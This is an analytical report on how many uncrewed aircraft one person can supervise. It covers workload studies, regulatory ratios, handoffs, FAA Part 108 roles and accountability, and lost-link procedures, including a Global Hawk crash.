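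Earlier research on other systems suggested that people perform worse when they are busy less than 40 percent or more than 70 percent of the time. Supervising six to ten aircraft would keep the simulated pilot between those limits. This estimate is generous, because the simulated pilot had no other work and moved instantly from one call to the next. Saephan and Sadler also question whether the limits apply to people supervising several aircraft.

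The experiment that supplied the recordings suggests that 12 aircraft would be too many. Twelve licensed pilots handled four simulated air taxis and then 12, or 12 and then four, using voice radio, text messages or both. With 12 aircraft, they rated their workload near the top of NASA's Task Load Index. They often used the wrong callsign or frequency, even with four aircraft. Text messages did not significantly reduce their workload, so replacing voice radio may help less than critics of voice radio hope. The pilots made the most errors when using voice alone, but they also responded much faster.

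### Dozens of delivery drones

Adams and colleagues expected the number of drones to make no difference to Wing's pilots. Each of their six pilots worked two one-hour sessions. In the first, three pilots supervised 10 nests with about 27 drones in flight, and the other three supervised 24 nests with about 31. In the second, all six supervised 24 nests with about 76 drones in flight on average. There were about 90 in the first week of testing and about 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find the reason for the difference.

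Every session had quiet periods, an encounter with one crewed aircraft, another with two, and a change in the weather. Sensors recorded the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and arm muscles. Software turned the recordings into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload. The pilots' overall scores never reached 60 and differed little between the conditions. The pilots also rated their own workload as low.

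Before the experiment, the researchers had built a model in which the workload of monitoring drones rises more and more slowly as their number grows, because people can scan a crowded display efficiently:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone, *n* is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers set *r*, the rate of growth, at 0.5 based on earlier projects. Going from 27 drones to 76 almost triples *n* but raises *w* by only about 20 percent. The full model, which adds traffic, weather and the experiment's own questions, still predicted overload, with average scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one. The pilots' measured scores were far lower, which is a good reason to distrust ratios based only on workload models.

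The pilots correctly answered about 93 percent of questions about the situation with the smaller fleets and 96 percent with the larger one. Only three wrong answers suggest that they were less aware when two crewed aircraft came close. One pilot gave two of them, missing the same question in both sessions, and the third was a "maybe" that the researchers marked as wrong. Most of the other errors came from pilots who had not noticed the change in the weather.

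Adams and colleagues go too far in saying that their results "debunk" the theory that supervising more aircraft harms a pilot's performance. All six pilots had the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice, and the researchers attribute the better answers to learning. Practice could have hidden any harm from supervising more drones, and a modest difference is easy to miss with only six people.

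Each drone also needed very little work from the pilot. Pilots could pause deliveries or order a drone to land, but the researchers left out the landing command because pilots rarely use it. A drone that almost never needs individual help has a very long neglect time, so even the old formula would allow a large fleet.

The number of nests may matter more than the number of drones. The three pilots with 24 nests clicked, zoomed and looked things up 90 percent more often than the three with 10, although their workload was about the same. Pilots did these things less often, on average, when the number of drones in flight more than doubled. But with only three pilots in each nest group, one unusually active pilot could account for much of the difference between the groups.

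### Four aircraft at a wildfire

Four aircraft can be harder to supervise than 76 if each of the four needs instructions. In October 2025, Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* described a simulation, again led by Adams, in which certified pilots each supervised four large aircraft dropping water or retardant on a fire. An "air boss", who coordinated the aircraft over the fire, gave orders by radio. The pilot had to find the right aircraft on the screen, send the command and repeat the order aloud. The simulated airport had no control tower, so the pilot also listened to radio calls from crewed aircraft and changed flight paths to avoid them.

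The pilots managed all four aircraft, even in complex situations, but performed worse when they had to avoid other traffic. The hardest case was when two aircraft entered the area at the same time from distant places, because a pilot dealing with one of them could miss the air boss's next order. The university does not say how many pilots took part or how much their performance declined, so the result does not show that four is a safe number. Still, it fits the arithmetic of simultaneous requests much better than the three wrong answers from Wing's pilots do.

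Researchers on an earlier project at NASA's Langley centre also expected difficulty somewhere above four aircraft, concluding that going from 4 to 10 vehicles would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display. They had shown operators static pictures of a screen with 10 vehicles, and the operators worried about having too much information to follow, Aerospace America reported. The team also flew five real drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one.

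Operators' opinions of a picture cannot show how many aircraft they could supervise before their performance failed. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the researchers present their work, therefore read too much into it when she took it as the first practical sign of a limit of about four. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the limit depends on what the operator has to do and that no single limit applies to all kinds of aircraft.

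### Three air taxis in controlled airspace

Wisk and NASA tested one supervisor for every three aircraft in a simulation they announced in July 2026. They connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View to a NASA simulator that surrounds air traffic controllers with a 360-degree view of an airport. The simulated air taxis flew fixed routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport under instrument flight rules, among conventional traffic. Controllers used their existing tools and procedures and spoke to Wisk's supervisors during normal flights and contingencies.

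According to Aerospace Testing International, the teams recorded how quickly supervisors responded to messages, how long tasks took, and how well supervisors maintained situation awareness. They measured workload with the Task Load Index and the Bedford scale, on which pilots judge how much spare capacity a task leaves them. These measures are sensible, especially because the scenarios included what Wisk considered the worst cases.

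Aerospace Testing International wrote that the simulation showed one supervisor can manage three aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, wrote more cautiously that the simulation evaluated whether one could. Neither article gives scores, response times or the number of supervisors, so a reader can conclude that supervisors completed the exercise, but not how close they came to being overloaded. The most useful figure would be how long the third aircraft waited when all three needed a decision.

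### Why the results differ

Supervisors do some tasks once for the whole fleet and repeat others for each aircraft. A Wing pilot watches one map of crewed traffic no matter how many drones are flying, but in Saephan and Sadler's model, each extra air taxi adds radio calls.

Those calls take up about 7 percent of the pilot's time for each aircraft. If pilots should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time, one pilot could handle ten aircraft. But suppose the pilot also spends 40 percent of the time watching traffic and weather, regardless of fleet size. That leaves 30 percent for radio calls, enough for only four aircraft. Two companies with identical aircraft could therefore need quite different ratios of aircraft to pilots if one flies in busier airspace.

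Adams made a similar argument at the July 2025 meeting of the NASA-sponsored forum. According to Aptima's record, she said that communication requirements, rather than the number of aircraft, had driven changes in workload and performance. She also listed other factors, including the person's role, the complexity of the surroundings and the size of the area. Samantha Emerson, the scientist who leads Aptima's work for NASA, later told DroneLife that the density and activity of other traffic also matter.

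The forum has also suggested counting exceptions (events that need a person) instead of aircraft. This is a better measure, but exceptions still become more frequent as the fleet grows. The number of aircraft therefore still matters unless each extra one adds almost no work, even on days when many things go wrong.

A ratio also doesn't account for some vehicles being harder to supervise than others. In a study by Wang and colleagues at Cranfield University, participants watched one vehicle at a time, so the study did not test ratios. But with only screens, their average awareness score was lower for the drone than for the self-driving car (16.0 versus 21.3), and their workload was higher (5.4 versus 4.7). Someone who can supervise three airport vehicles may therefore not be able to supervise three aircraft. Adding the vibrating vest raised the awareness score for the drone to 21.5, about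 the same as for the car without it, and did not significantly increase workload, so a better display might allow a higher ratio.

### The ratios regulators accept

Regulators have had to approve operations before researchers agreed on the limits. At the July 2025 meeting, officials from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, described these ratios:

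| Operation | People to aircraft |
|---|---|
| Crop spraying in New Zealand, close to the ground | 1:3 at most |
| Typical European operations | 1:4 |
| Some European operators flying beyond visual line of sight | 1:10 |
| A drone light show | 2:600, with four observers and a project manager |

The light show has by far the highest ratio of drones to pilots, but its drones follow a rehearsed programme over a controlled site, so the two pilots do not have to choose 600 routes or discuss them with controllers. A spraying drone's work is much less predictable because there are trees, power lines and people around the edge of the field.

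Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol explained that each European operator must use a formal risk assessment to convince its regulator that one person can safely supervise the proposed number of flights. That number depends on the expected workload, including work caused by contingencies. A supervisor with four aircraft may look underused on a normal day because some capacity is kept free for contingencies. New Zealand was taking a similarly gradual approach to larger aircraft. Its regulator had proposed a trial with two aircraft on the same route under instrument flight rules, first at different heights and then with one overtaking the other or flying in the opposite direction.

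The United States has no general ratio of aircraft to supervisors. ASSURE (2021), a university research alliance that works for the FAA, noted that the rule for small drones prohibits one person from operating several at once. Companies can ask for a waiver, and those that fly under the rules for air carriers can apply for exemptions. Tim Beglau of the FAA told the meeting that the agency looks at how people and systems handle emergencies and share information, and how closely a person has to monitor each aircraft. These criteria suit the evidence better than a fixed number would, but they leave companies less certain of what the agency will approve.

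None of these figures is a measured limit of human ability. An approval for ten aircraft means that a regulator accepted an operator's case for having one person supervise ten, with a particular system in a particular place. It does not show that an eleventh would be dangerous, or that one person at another company could safely supervise ten.

### Handing an aircraft to someone else

Handoffs relieve supervisors who have too much to do, but they may also happen when an aircraft takes off or lands, when something breaks, or when the airspace gets busier, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations*.

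In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff asked 13 experts how remote pilots should hand off large cargo aircraft. In May 2022, six air traffic controllers, three commercial pilots, three remote pilots and a flight dispatcher discussed 25 invented scenarios. They did not try their ideas in a simulator, so their suggestions are informed advice that still needs testing.

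The researchers assumed that different pilots would supervise aircraft on the ground, near airports and in cruise. A single flight might then be handed over four times: after taxiing, after the climb, before the approach and after landing. Each pilot would know the local weather and traffic, so might be able to supervise more aircraft. If one pilot supervised each flight from start to finish, there would be fewer handoffs, but the pilot might have to track conditions in several distant places.

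Put together, the experts' suggestions for an unplanned handoff would work roughly like this:

1. The supervisor, a dispatcher or a software tool notices that the workload is becoming too high. A dispatcher who sees a runway closing can give a warning before the extra work begins.
2. Software lists colleagues who have time to help and already know the area and the phase of flight.
3. The supervisor decides which aircraft to hand over.
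4. A colleague looks at the flight and decides whether to accept it.
5. Software fills in a checklist with the aircraft's position, height, speed, past and expected clearances, faults and nearby traffic. The colleague checks every item and reads any notes the supervisor has made during the flight.
6. The two transfer control at a quiet moment. A good one is near the boundary between two air traffic sectors, after the last instruction from one controller and before the first call to the next.

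For planned handoffs, some experts also wanted the new pilot to watch the flight for a while beforehand and the old pilot to keep watching afterwards, so that they had a chance to catch misunderstandings. Others objected that this would occupy two people with one aircraft and so reduce how many aircraft the team could supervise.

Experts also disagree about which aircraft to hand over. Langley's rule favours handing over the "unhealthy" one, after considering how long the work will take and whether it needs constant attention. Most pilots in Wolter and Davikoff's study initially preferred to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand over the healthy ones, because explaining a developing problem takes time they might not have.

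The better choice probably depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose it takes 90 seconds to brief a colleague on a faulty aircraft and 20 seconds on a healthy one. A supervisor with three aircraft can hand over the two healthy ones in 40 seconds and keep the faulty one, which she understands best. With ten aircraft, handing over the nine healthy ones would take three minutes, so Langley's rule of handing over the faulty one would be quicker. But if the faulty aircraft is about to land, even 90 seconds may be too long, and the supervisor should probably keep it and leave the others to their automation until it has landed.

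The pilots in the study allowed for exceptions. A healthy aircraft approaching a busy airport may be harder to explain than a faulty one cruising in empty airspace, so the supervisor might keep the healthy one. The experts also suggested handing over a task instead of an aircraft. For example, a colleague could take the radio calls for ten minutes while the original supervisor kept control.

Hately told the July 2025 meeting that going from one operator to two had caused confusion in some operations where their roles were less clearly defined. His account was anecdotal and included no figures, but such confusion could easily arise during a handoff. Each supervisor might leave an alert for the other to answer, or both might think they have control and send conflicting commands. Pilots in a shared cockpit guard against this by saying aloud who has control. Remote supervisors need an equally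 clear signal, such as a display that shows one name beside each aircraft. An Army speaker at the same meeting said the system must also verify that the person taking over has permission to control the aircraft.

Coordination takes time even when nobody is confused. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to examine how sharing several aircraft between several operators makes the work more complex. In the first fan-out example, one supervisor could handle five aircraft. If two supervisors share a fleet and each spends an extra 10 seconds per intervention keeping the other informed, the formula gives each of them 120/(30 + 10) + 1 = 4 aircraft. Together they can supervise eight, two fewer than if they worked separately.

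A handoff also requires a colleague with time to accept it. When a storm affects every aircraft in a region, all the supervisors may be busy at once. Wolter and Davikoff's experts considered keeping a standby pilot for this, but gave the idea little support because it would undermine the savings from having fewer pilots. An operator without standby staff therefore has to keep its everyday ratio of aircraft to supervisors low enough that supervisors can take on another aircraft.

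## Who may do the job and who answers for the flight

A regulator that lets one person supervise ten aircraft must also decide what qualifications that person needs and who answers for an accident. Aviation law offers two models. In one, a licensed remote pilot commands each flight. In the other, the operating company is responsible and appoints people to defined roles that may not require a licence. Many countries combine the two, but the United States has proposed something close to a pure company model for drones flying beyond visual line of sight.

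### A licensed pilot in command

American law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority on its operation. Part 107, the rule for small drones, gives the remote pilot the same responsibility and authority. UC Drones' *Chapter 3 Roles and Responsibilities*, part of a University of California manual, explains that the remote pilot makes the final decision on whether to start or end a flight and must refuse one she judges unsafe. In an emergency, she may break the flight rules as far as necessary, for example by climbing above the normal height limit to avoid a helicopter.

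This gives one person a clear right to say no, but it also makes her responsible for a lot. An industry writer in DRONELIFE points out that under Part 107 the individual bore all the responsibility, even when flying for a company. Waivers for company-wide operations had to be in one person's name, which made them hard to arrange.

Remote pilots' qualifications vary widely. Applicants for a Part 107 certificate take a written test but no flight test, so someone can hold one without having flown a drone. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flights, has much more demanding standards for its remote pilot licence, in effect since November 2022. National authorities issue the licence, which is meant for international flights under instrument flight rules. Applicants must be at least 18, pass a medical examination,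 complete approved training and demonstrate their competence, including in abnormal and emergency situations.

The model becomes awkward when one pilot commands several aircraft. In Boeing's plan, the supervisor takes legal responsibility for each air taxi by accepting its flight file, so she could command three flights while giving her attention to one. If one of the other two then makes a poor diversion by itself, she is still legally its commander.

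### Part 108 and the company that answers

The FAA (2025) published its Part 108 proposal in August 2025. It covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds loaded and fly no higher than 400 feet, for work such as deliveries, crop spraying and surveying. It does not cover Wisk's air taxis or Reliable Robotics' Caravans. The White House's regulatory review office received the final version on 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the review was still under way the morning after the FAA missed its 7 December deadline. The final rule may therefore differ from the proposal.

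A company would need either a permit, for lower-risk work with a limited fleet, or a certificate, for larger or riskier operations. According to FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency's own summary, two people would then matter most:

- **The operations supervisor** is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation. This includes making sure that flights meet the regulations and that everyone involved has the right training.
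- **The flight coordinator** oversees the aircraft directly and intervenes if necessary to keep them safe.

The flight coordinator therefore does work like that of Wing's supervisors. The operations supervisor, despite the title, is closer to a chief of operations and might never look at an individual flight.

The fact sheet lists the two roles under certificated operators. The NAAA, an association of American agricultural aviators, reads the proposal as requiring both roles for operators with permits too. An explainer by Pilot Institute, which sells drone pilot courses, lists one exception, which is that recreational flyers would not need an operations supervisor.

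Pilot Institute also quotes the proposal as calling the operations supervisor "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of all the company's drones. American law describes a pilot in command in almost the same words. The FAA would give this authority to a manager instead of the person watching the flight, and leave the flight coordinator with "tactical oversight".

#### Qualifications and training

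Neither the operations supervisor nor the flight coordinator would need a pilot certificate. An operations supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and the company would judge whether that was enough. A flight coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the make and model of aircraft, then five hours every 12 months to stay current, according to Pilot Institute. Companies would be responsible for training their staff, and companies with certificates would need a formal training programme.

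The FAA also proposes to limit work to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of continuous rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. Fourteen hours is a long time to watch a screen on which little happens, given the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited. The limit covers the whole working day, so a company could rotate people through shorter spells at the screens, but the daily limit alone would not require this.

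#### Aircraft per coordinator

The proposal sets no single limit on how many drones a coordinator may oversee. Manufacturers would have to state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in their manuals, according to Pilot Institute, and the FAA would evaluate, case by case, plans to fly several drones. The separate permit caps, such as 100 aircraft for package delivery and 25 for surveying, limit a company's fleet, not one person's workload.

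Some readers of the draft expect stricter limits. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes it as allowing one person to oversee a fleet in some highly automated operations but only one drone in others. A company planning its staffing would need the FAA to clarify this, because the difference could decide whether the business makes money.

#### Emergencies and cyber-attacks

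The company would have to write emergency procedures and plan for lost links. The aircraft would have to stay stable by itself in normal and abnormal conditions, and the coordinator could intervene only through a simplified set of commands. Companies would report events such as unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, and failures of the outside data services that help keep drones apart.

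Companies would have to protect their networks, devices and data from unauthorised access, prepare for and respond to attacks, and collect data on how well their defences work. Manufacturers would have to protect the aircraft against deliberate electronic interference. *Hacker No Fly Zone*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the data service providers would have cybersecurity duties too. Companies would have to report security events within 96 hours and most other events within ten days. The Transportation Security Administration would vet coordinators and operations supervisors, with checks that may include fingerprints and criminal records.

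Most of this happens before or after the coordinator's part in an attack. A company could have excellent network defences and prompt reporting, yet employ a coordinator who does not recognise a false position on the map. Preparing for attacks ought to include preparing the coordinator, but the FAA's summary leaves it to the company to decide how.

### Europe and Canada keep a qualified pilot

The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. The "open" category covers low-risk flights within sight, which need no prior approval. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as passenger flights, under rules much like those for crewed aviation. Most commercial flights beyond visual line of sight fall in between, in the "specific" category, where the company usually has to assess the risk and get an authorisation.

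The usual method scores the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the combined result determines how strong the safeguards, including training, must be. For a low-risk inspection over farmland, the company may simply declare that its pilots have had suitable training. For a high-risk flight over a city, an independent body must check the course and the pilots' competence.

European law still requires a remote pilot for these flights, and the authorisation sets the details of the pilot's training. Every such pilot must be able to apply contingency and emergency procedures, manage the flight path and the automation, maintain situation awareness, manage workload and, where relevant, hand an aircraft over. Contingency procedures deal with an abnormal flight that the crew can still bring under control, such as a drone blown off its route. Emergency procedures apply once the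 crew has lost control of the situation, for example when the drone is about to leave the area set aside for it and does not respond to commands.

Canada's rules for lower-risk flights beyond visual line of sight came fully into force in November 2025. They require both the company and the pilot to hold a certificate. The pilot must complete at least 20 hours of ground school, pass a written examination and then pass a flight review with an examiner. Before any flight, procedures must be in place for emergencies, including a failed control station, a lost link and a fly-away, in which the drone flies off and no longer responds to commands.

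| | Who answers for the flight | What the person must show | Preparation for emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO licence | Remote pilot in command, alongside the operator | Medical fitness, approved training, tested competence | Training and assessment include abnormal and emergency situations |
| EU "specific" category | Operator and remote pilot, each with set duties | Competence that rises with the risk of the flight | Pilot must be able to apply contingency and emergency procedures |
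| Canada, lower-risk flights | Certified operator and certified pilot | Ground school, written examination, flight review | Procedures for listed failures before each flight |
| Proposed Part 108 | Company, through its operations supervisor | Five supervised hours and company training | Company procedures, automatic responses, coordinator's intervention |

Canada's approach suggests that a country can combine the two models. The FAA could hold companies accountable and still test the people who watch the aircraft.

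### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Andy Lacher of NASA distinguishes between authority, responsibility and accountability, words that people often use interchangeably. The three terms were also a topic at a 2025 meeting of NASA's working group. In their usual senses, authority is the power to decide or act, responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and accountability means having to explain the result and bear the consequences.

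Engineers can assign tasks to an aircraft's software and give it the authority to act without human approval, as Wisk's air taxis do when they avoid other traffic. But accountability has to stay with people and companies, because nobody can fine a flight computer or take away its licence.

Suppose a delivery drone loses satellite navigation and begins to drift towards a school. The flight coordinator is responsible for intervening, but her authority covers only the commands on her screen, perhaps "land now" and "return", and the software decides exactly where to land. If "land now" would put the drone down in the playground, none of her commands would let her meet her duty to prevent harm. Under Part 108, the company would be accountable to the FAA for the outcome.

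Critics of Part 108 object to this gap. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, reports that industry groups and many operators thought limiting coordinators to high-level commands removed a human safety backstop. DroneXL (2025) reported Pilot Institute's objection that coordinators could not take manual control when satellite navigation failed.

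Manual control would help less than the critics suppose in an operation like Wing's, where supervisors have no live pictures from the drones. A coordinator who steered by hand after losing a drone's position could not see where it was going. The critics' objection is stronger for operators who fly one drone with a camera, such as a fire department searching a hillside, because their pilots can see where they are going and already know how to steer by hand.

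### The moral crumple zone

The coordinator may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

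The clearest example is a road accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and too little protection against complacency. The car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

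Watching the road was the driver's job, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, without enough safeguards, and she was the only one to face a criminal charge. A supervisor of 30 drones who misses one of several alerts could be in a worse position, because she might miss it while doing her job properly.

The FAA's proposal partly addresses this by making the company the main target of enforcement. If a company's coordinators keep missing alerts, the agency could act against its permit or certificate, which gives managers a reason to fix the display or hire more people. European law has a principle called just culture, which generally protects aviation staff from punishment when they report honest mistakes, but not when they are guilty of gross negligence or deliberate violations. This protection helps companies learn about problems, but it does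 not rule out prosecution after a death.

The company model could also just move the crumple zone, so that blame falls on a different employee with little control over the flight. The operations supervisor would be the "final authority" for every drone in the fleet, including on flights they learned about only afterwards. Companies would also have to record who was assigned to each flight, so a coordinator's name would be easy to find after an accident. Investigators need these records, but the records are fair to the coordinator only if they also show which alerts appeared and when, and which commands were available.

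Removing the certificate also makes it harder for a coordinator to defend a decision to refuse an unsafe flight. A pilot can point to her legal duty and the licence she could lose, while a coordinator has only company policy, which her manager can change. An explicit legal right to stop a flight would give coordinators some of the pilot's protection without requiring a pilot's licence.

### Should the job be open to people who are not pilots?

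The argument for opening the job to people without pilot certificates is that the work differs from a pilot's. The FAA thinks a pilot certificate does not suit the kind of aircraft and operation it has in mind. The traditional certificate tests whether people can control an aircraft from on board, while a coordinator sends commands to an aircraft that flies itself. Months of learning to land a small aeroplane in a crosswind would do little to help a coordinator decide whether to pause 40 deliveries. Requiring that training would raise costs and exclude people who might be very good at the job, such as experienced dispatchers.

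The US Army has long used enlisted soldiers who are not qualified to pilot crewed aircraft to operate large drones such as the Gray Eagle, which takes off and lands automatically. These soldiers take a long military course, so their example supports dropping the pilot's licence much more than it supports treating five hours of experience as enough.

The Transportation Trades Department, a group of 39 American transport unions, made the main case against the proposal in its comment, *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025). It argued that pilots keep many of their duties when they move to the ground, and asked for training and certification equivalent to those of commercial pilots. It said five hours was too few because other commercial operations require at least 25 hours of revenue flying with a check pilot. It also opposed letting coordinators earn their hours on training flights, because training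 never fully reproduces real work.

Pilot Institute compared coordinators with the dispatchers who help plan and follow airline flights. Dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training, while a coordinator would face no standard examination. The company warned that some operators would offer only minimal training. It proposed that coordinators hold the Part 107 certificate with an additional rating for autonomous flights, including a written FAA examination.

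Both critics have an interest in the outcome, since the unions represent pilots and Pilot Institute sells courses. So do the companies that would save money on staff. These interests don't show who is right, and neither do Wisk's tests of pilots and non-pilots, for which the company gave no figures.

The main weakness of both the five-hour and 25-hour rules seems to be that most new coordinators would start work without having handled a real problem. If a drone needs human help once in 1,000 flight hours, a trainee watching one drone has about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing it happen in five hours, and about a 1 in 40 chance in 25 hours. The union's preference for revenue flights could make this worse, because an instructor cannot sensibly stage a failure over a customer's house, as they could in training.

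Knowledge of aviation is harder to do without. Wing's pilots spent more time looking at crewed aircraft than at their own drones, and a coordinator who understands why a helicopter is circling can better predict where it will go next. But a low-flying crop duster without a transmitter might not appear on her map, and in that case no licence would help her avoid it. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some places. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026, after strong opposition from pilots' groups.

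The risk also varies too much for one standard. A five-pound drone delivering a sandwich and a 1,320-pound drone spraying a field could both fly under Part 108. DLA Piper reported that industry organisations told the FAA its requirements for safety systems and personnel would burden small operators too much. The unions found the personnel standards too lax. Europe requires more training as the risk rises, which addresses both complaints better than requiring the same number of hours for every operation.

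On the whole, there is a good case for dropping the traditional pilot certificate but a weak one for having no outside test. A coordinator's examination could cover airspace, weather, radio failures, the limits of the automation and the signs of false navigation data, without testing landings. Independent examiners could also watch candidates handle a simulated emergency, which would show much more about their readiness than a logbook of five uneventful hours.

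## Recovering from a failure in flight

When an aircraft develops a fault, its supervisor has to notice it, diagnose it, choose a response, command that response or confirm that the aircraft has begun it, tell controllers and colleagues, redistribute the other aircraft, and return to normal. The table shows these seven steps for the freighter with falling oil pressure, whose supervisor is now responsible for three other aircraft.

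| Step | What the supervisor does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees a low oil pressure alert | There is no alert, or she is busy with another aircraft |
| Diagnose | Checks engine temperature and power to tell a leak from a faulty sensor | She accepts the first explanation that fits |
| Choose | Compares the stored alternate airport with a nearer one | The stored plan is out of date, or she misunderstands it |
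| Command or confirm | Accepts the diversion and checks that the aircraft turns and descends | She assumes that the aircraft has done what she wanted |
| Tell | Gives the controller the new route and warns the airport | The message arrives after the aircraft has turned |
| Redistribute | Hands over or holds the other three aircraft | Nobody is free, or another aircraft meets the same problem |
| Return to normal | Takes her aircraft back once the freighter is safely down | She resumes flights before anyone knows the cause |

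The order of the recovery steps can change because aircraft start some responses by themselves. A mistake can also stay hidden for several steps. For example, a supervisor who misunderstands the stored plan may not realize it until the aircraft fails to land.

### Lost link

The FAA counts the command link as lost if either its uplink (for commands) or its downlink (for the aircraft's status) fails. If only the uplink fails, the supervisor may still be able to monitor the aircraft, but it will not respond to her commands. If only the downlink fails, her commands may get through, but she cannot see the result.

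The crew has to make most decisions about a lost link before takeoff, including where the aircraft will leave its planned route and where it will land. *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program* (Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues) describes how NASA's Langley centre does this with small drones. The remote pilot programs the lost-link response, the return to the launch point and the geofence, a boundary that the drone must stay inside. The pilot also reviews possible emergency landing sites. A mistake in these settings is easy to miss because the drone may make many flights without using them.

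A supervisor who loses one link to a drone can still command it through a backup. Langley's drones had a main link through the workstation and a backup through a tablet on the mobile phone network, which would keep working if the control room lost power or its internet connection. If one link stayed down for 15 seconds, the remote pilot had to switch to the other and command the drone to return.

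If both links to the drone fail, the supervisor can follow it on a separate display that combines radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast, and tell colleagues where it is. The drone may climb or descend to avoid traffic on its way home, so she may have to explain a manoeuvre that she did not order and cannot stop. She can also have the landing area cleared and keep her other aircraft out of the way.

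#### What controllers need to know, and when

Larger aircraft share airspace with airliners, so controllers need to know what an aircraft will do if it loses its link. Its transponder, the radio that identifies it on radar, can switch automatically to code 7400. This shows that the link has failed but not where the aircraft will go, so controllers also need its stored route so that they can move other traffic and warn neighbouring sectors.

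In an FAA study, *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) tested how soon controllers need the route. Ten controllers each worked 14 half-hour simulations of high-altitude airspace used by flights to and from the San Francisco area. In 12 of them, an uncrewed cargo aircraft lost its link and later turned onto a new route. The controllers received the route one or four minutes after the 7400 code appeared, and the aircraft turned two or four minutes after that.

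The route had seven parts. The remote pilot read it out by radio, a researcher delivered it on paper, or software displayed it for the controller to accept. The table shows the average time between controllers receiving the route and entering it into the air traffic computer, and how they rated the extra workload.

| How the route arrived | First entry | Final entry | Workload from the lost link (1–10) |
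|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot's voice | 105 seconds | 228 seconds | 5.8 |
| Paper | 43 seconds | 110 seconds | 5.4 |
| Software | 58 seconds | 63 seconds | 3.5 |

When the route came by voice, controllers took about two minutes from the first entry to the last. If the aircraft turned after two minutes, many controllers had not finished entering the route, so the computer could not yet give neighbouring sectors the right one.

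Thompson and colleagues suggested that controllers receive the route within two minutes and that the aircraft make no turn for at least four minutes after that. These figures are reasonable, but the experiment did not establish them as exact limits. It tested route delivery delays of one and four minutes, not two, and the longest time before a turn was four minutes. Controllers who received the route by voice made their final entry after an average of 228 seconds, which would leave only 12 seconds before a turn at four minutes. Remote pilots who have to read out a complicated route should probably allow longer.

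When the pilot dictated the route, controllers rated overall safety at 6.9 out of 10 if it arrived after one minute and 8.5 if it arrived after four. After one minute, they may still have been moving other traffic. When software sent the route, they rated safety above 9 with either delay. Across all the simulations, aircraft came too close to each other only three times, and the aircraft with the lost link was never involved. Late entries made the controllers' work harder, but the simulations provide no evidence that they caused a near-collision.

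The suggested times affect where planners should put the turn. The slower cargo aircraft in the study cruised at 214 knots, so it would cover about 21 nautical miles in the full six minutes. The researchers had the aircraft turn at a fix, a named point on its route, so that controllers would know exactly where it would turn. If an aircraft lost its link five miles before one fix, it would have to continue to a later one to give controllers enough time.

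#### A Global Hawk that would not land

In August 2021 a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance aircraft, crashed in North Dakota more than an hour after the first fault. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED*, a pilot's workstation froze at about 6:16 a.m. Investigators linked the freeze to a burst of detailed status requests, which no written procedure covered. The aircraft began flying home on its stored route.

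The pilot disconnected the frozen workstation too late, so the aircraft did not descend as planned. It instead began a stored go-around, a route for abandoning one landing and attempting another. A second crew, responsible for takeoffs and landings, then connected to the aircraft.

The new pilot was slow to set up his workstation and then overrode the aircraft's height instead of sending a new route. This left it about 4,000 feet too high at the start of its final approach. Neither he nor his instructor noticed this or knew that the go-around logic required them to send a new route after the aircraft passed that point a second time. The aircraft tried to land, overshot the base and hit a field 6.8 miles north of the runway. CHIRP's *USAF RQ-4B Accident Report* gives the time of the crash as 7:27. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft had cost about $64 million.

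The crews had 71 minutes and a working connection for the final approach, so a shortage of time does not explain the accident. They knew that something had failed but did not know what the aircraft would do next, and they did not check that their commands had worked. CHIRP, a British charity that collects aviation safety reports, commented that the pilots quickly fell behind the aircraft's programmed logic because they did not understand it. It added that a pilot on board might have been more likely to notice the height error. That is plausible, but a display comparing the aircraft's height with the height it needed at the next point might have made the error just as noticeable.

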